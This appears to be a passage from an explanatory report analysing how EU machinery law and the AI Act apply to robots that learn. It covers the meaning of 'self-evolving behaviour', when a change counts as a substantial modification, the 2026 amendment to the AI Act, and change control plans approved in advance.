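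A control system with self-evolving behaviour has to meet the three extra requirements even if the behaviour has nothing to do with safety, but a notified body, which is an outside organisation, has to assess it only when the behaviour ensures a safety function. A robot can therefore learn a great deal after sale without one having checked it.

### The dispute over "self-evolving"

Both sets of rules depend on the term "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation does not define. Cristal Standards (2025) reports considerable debate about its meaning among AI practitioners and legal experts. A narrow reading covers only machines that go on learning after sale, while a wide reading includes any trained model, even one whose parameters never change after training. Intertek, a testing and certification company, takes the wide reading.

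Suppose a robot has a built-in camera system that stops the arm when a neural network recognises a person. The manufacturer trained the network in 2026 and froze it before sale. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer can assess the whole robot itself, but on the wide reading, a notified body has to assess the camera system.

The wording favours the narrow reading. A frozen network always responds to the same image in the same way, so it is odd to call its behaviour evolving. Annex I also refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and "self-evolving" would be redundant there if it covered every trained model. Annex III likewise refers to an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle.

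The reasons for the rule support the wide reading. In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, the European Union justifies outside assessment by the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. A frozen network also depends on its training data, and is as hard to inspect as one that is still learning. Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The frozen camera system can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its rules for recognising people, so it arguably meets only the first half of that description.

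The narrow reading seems slightly stronger legally, because recitals can help a court interpret the binding text but can't override it. The wide reading is better for safety, because a network that fails to recognise a crouching worker is dangerous whether or not it is still learning. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a manufacturer that relies on a network that no longer learns would be wise to involve a notified body, since a wrong guess would leave its robot without a legally required assessment.

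Some systems in earlier sections don't fit either reading well. The behaviour of Physical Intelligence's VLA evolves from one version to the next, but people choose the data and decide when to update, so it is debatable whether the behaviour is *self*-evolving. The assembly arm's behaviour does evolve by itself, but simply recording the highest speed so far may not count as machine learning. If it doesn't, the arm would need no notified body, although the general ban on hazardous changes to settings would still apply.

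### How the rules apply to three robots

A robot arm may learn quicker paths at work while a fixed controller stops it 0.89 m from anyone. Its safety function doesn't learn, so the manufacturer can do the assessment itself. But because the arm's paths change after sale, the manufacturer must also keep the arm within its task and movement space, keep records of the controller's decisions, and make sure someone can correct the arm.

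The classification changes if the learned policy also steers around people and the manufacturer relies on this to reduce the risk of a collision. Steering is then a safety function and needs outside assessment. If the risk assessment relies only on the stop, steering is not a safety function, even if it also helps avoid collisions. The manufacturer therefore partly chooses the category by deciding what to rely on, which is reasonable as long as the fixed controller reduces the risk enough by itself.

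A second arm uses a learned model to set its protective distance. If the model keeps learning after sale, both readings of "self-evolving" require a notified body to assess it. If the model is frozen, only the wide reading does. But assessment can't make a hazardous setting lawful, so the design still needs a verified minimum distance, such as the 0.89 m.

Even with a minimum, Annex III causes another difficulty, because it allows protective devices to be adjustable "only by means of an intentional action". An arm that changes its distance whenever a new worker arrives seems to break this rule, because nobody has decided on the change. But a reading that strict would also forbid an arm to use its own current speed to recalculate the distance, even though doing so is safe. A sensible interpretation would let the machine apply a fixed formula to new measurements but not change the formula or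 its worst-case values. The learned walking speed would then be unlawful, because it replaces the worst-case value and stays in force after the worker has left. The Regulation doesn't make this distinction, however, and someone could argue that the walking speed is just another measurement.

A third robot receives a retrained policy after sale. Whether it needs a new conformity assessment depends on whether the update is a "substantial modification". Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change after sale is substantial only if

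- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk; and
- it makes it necessary either to add guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or to take extra measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must arrange a new assessment, except consumers who modify a machine for their own use. The definition makes no exception for machines sold before January 2027.

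If the manufacturer retrains the policy every week as planned, the updates are never substantial modifications, no matter how much they increase the risk. However, the original risk assessment must still cover how the machine's behaviour is intended to change and, according to recital 32, foreseen software updates. The manufacturer must also correct, withdraw or recall a machine that it has reason to believe doesn't comply.

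Suppose the factory's owner fine-tunes the policy in a way the manufacturer didn't plan. The new version lengthens the robot's reaction time by 56 milliseconds, so the arm needs about 1.04 m instead of 0.89 m. This increases the risk, but the owner can remove the added risk by changing the distance setting, without adding a guard or a protective device. Read literally, the definition therefore doesn't cover this update. Recital 26 refers more broadly to changes that require "new significant protective measures", and a court might decide that a longer distance is one. Otherwise, the definition misses a dangerous kind of update, in which a previously safe setting becomes unsafe although the machine looks the same. The owner may still have other duties, because member states can make their own rules to protect workers who use machines.

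The records have a similar gap. Weekly retraining produces 260 versions of the policy in five years, but the five-year log covers only "safety software". The manufacturer could argue that the policy isn't safety software, even though a slower policy can make the protective distance too short. Another section requires the machine to collect evidence of any change to its installed software, but sets no period for keeping that evidence.

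### The 2026 amendment

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, whose main safety duties concern high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The high-risk requirements therefore no longer apply directly to machinery, as they do to Section A products alongside the law on each product. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

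The new requirements will have to reflect the Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Monitoring could be very useful, because manufacturers can't find out from tests before sale how workers' habits will change beside the robot. For about 18 months, from January 2027 until the new requirements start on 2 August 2028, the only rules on learning that manufacturers must follow will be those already in the Machinery Regulation. The Act's own requirements for AI in other products start on the same day.

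The amendment also revised the Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or better performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The Machinery Regulation defines "safety component" more narrowly than the AI Act. The component must be designed or intended to fulfil a safety function, the supplier must sell it separately, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. The same software can therefore meet one definition and not the other. A policy that makes coffee isn't a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, because its purpose isn't safety and the robot can't work without it. Under the AI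 Act, its status depends on what happens when it fails. A verified stop should prevent the arm from striking anyone, but the robot could still pour hot coffee over someone's hand, which is a good reason to count the policy as a safety component.

Even then, the system is high-risk only if the product also requires a third-party conformity assessment. An ordinary robot normally needs this assessment only if it has a built-in self-evolving safety function. The coffee policy would therefore probably not be subject to the new AI requirements, even though it is a safety component.

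This makes the dispute over "self-evolving" more important. On the wide reading, the robot with the frozen camera system needs a notified body and will probably have to meet the new AI requirements from 2028. On the narrow reading, neither obligation applies, even though the camera system keeps the arm from hitting people.

### Standards for changed applications and balancing robots

Manufacturers can use standards to show that a machine complies. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

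The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for the application or cell in which it works. An application includes the robot, tool, workpiece and task, so a change to any of them can invalidate the original risk assessment. A heavier workpiece, for example, lengthens the protective distance, so an engineer who changes the workpiece should repeat the risk assessment and recheck the safety settings before anyone works beside the robot.

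It is harder to know when to reassess the application if the robot learns gradually, because the application doesn't change on a single day. The integrator, the company that sets up the cell, could decide in advance that any path outside a certain volume, or any speed or load above a certain value, counts as a new application. The robot would then have to stay within those limits until someone had reassessed the application.

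Robots that balance need further rules, because they can fall over when they lose power. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to cut the power to its motors after a normal stop. It also requires an emergency stop to end the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, but a humanoid that cuts its power beside a worker may fall on them. ISO plans a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively control their stability, whether they move on legs or wheels.

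The Regulation also allows an "operational stop", in which the motors keep their power while the machine monitors and maintains the stop. This suits a robot that has to balance while standing still. However, the Regulation permits it only where "operational reasons" require it, and keeping a robot from falling on someone is a safety reason. A dedicated standard could specify when such a robot may keep its power on and how it should lower itself to the floor if its balance controller fails.

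An update to a balancing robot is also more likely to count as a substantial modification. If a retrained balancing policy falls more often, and the manufacturer didn't plan the change, the robot may need extra measures to ensure its stability. Such measures are explicitly part of the definition, so the update could require a new assessment, while an equally risky update to a bench-mounted arm might not.

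### Approving later changes in advance

The Machinery Regulation excludes planned changes from the definition of a substantial modification but doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A manufacturer could write "regular improvements to the policy" in its risk assessment and claim to have planned every later version.

The AI Act defines a substantial change more exactly. A change after sale is substantial if the provider didn't plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. This definition is broader than the one for machinery because it doesn't depend on whether the machine needs a new guard. It could therefore cover the policy that reacts 56 milliseconds later. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider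 determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the initial assessment.

These rules on new assessments are in Article 43 of the Act, which is not among the articles the European Union has told the Commission to carry over to machinery. The Commission can add health and safety requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and could use them to make manufacturers document planned changes in detail. But it can't use this power to change the definition of a substantial modification, which is in Article 3 of that Regulation.

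The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan may need a new application.

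A plan for a laundry-folding robot could allow retraining on new kinds of clothing, as long as the arm never lifted more than 2 kg or moved faster than 1 m/s, and each control cycle took no more than 100 milliseconds. Each new version would also have to pass a fixed set of tests, with the same filter and fallback that the robot has in use. The plan would not cover teaching the robot to iron, because a hot iron is a new hazard. The limits on load, speed and delay would be the most valuable part of the plan, since the protective distance depends on all three.

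For most robots, European machinery law provides no equivalent authority to approve such a plan, because the manufacturer assesses its own product. Where a notified body is involved, it could examine the plan along with the risk assessment, which already has to cover foreseen updates. This would require no change in the law, but the notified body would probably see plans only from manufacturers whose safety functions learn, and not from a company that retrains a policy behind a fixed controller.

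A plan approved in advance also can't show how people will respond to a new version, so it should require the company to install each version on a few robots first and watch how people behave around them.
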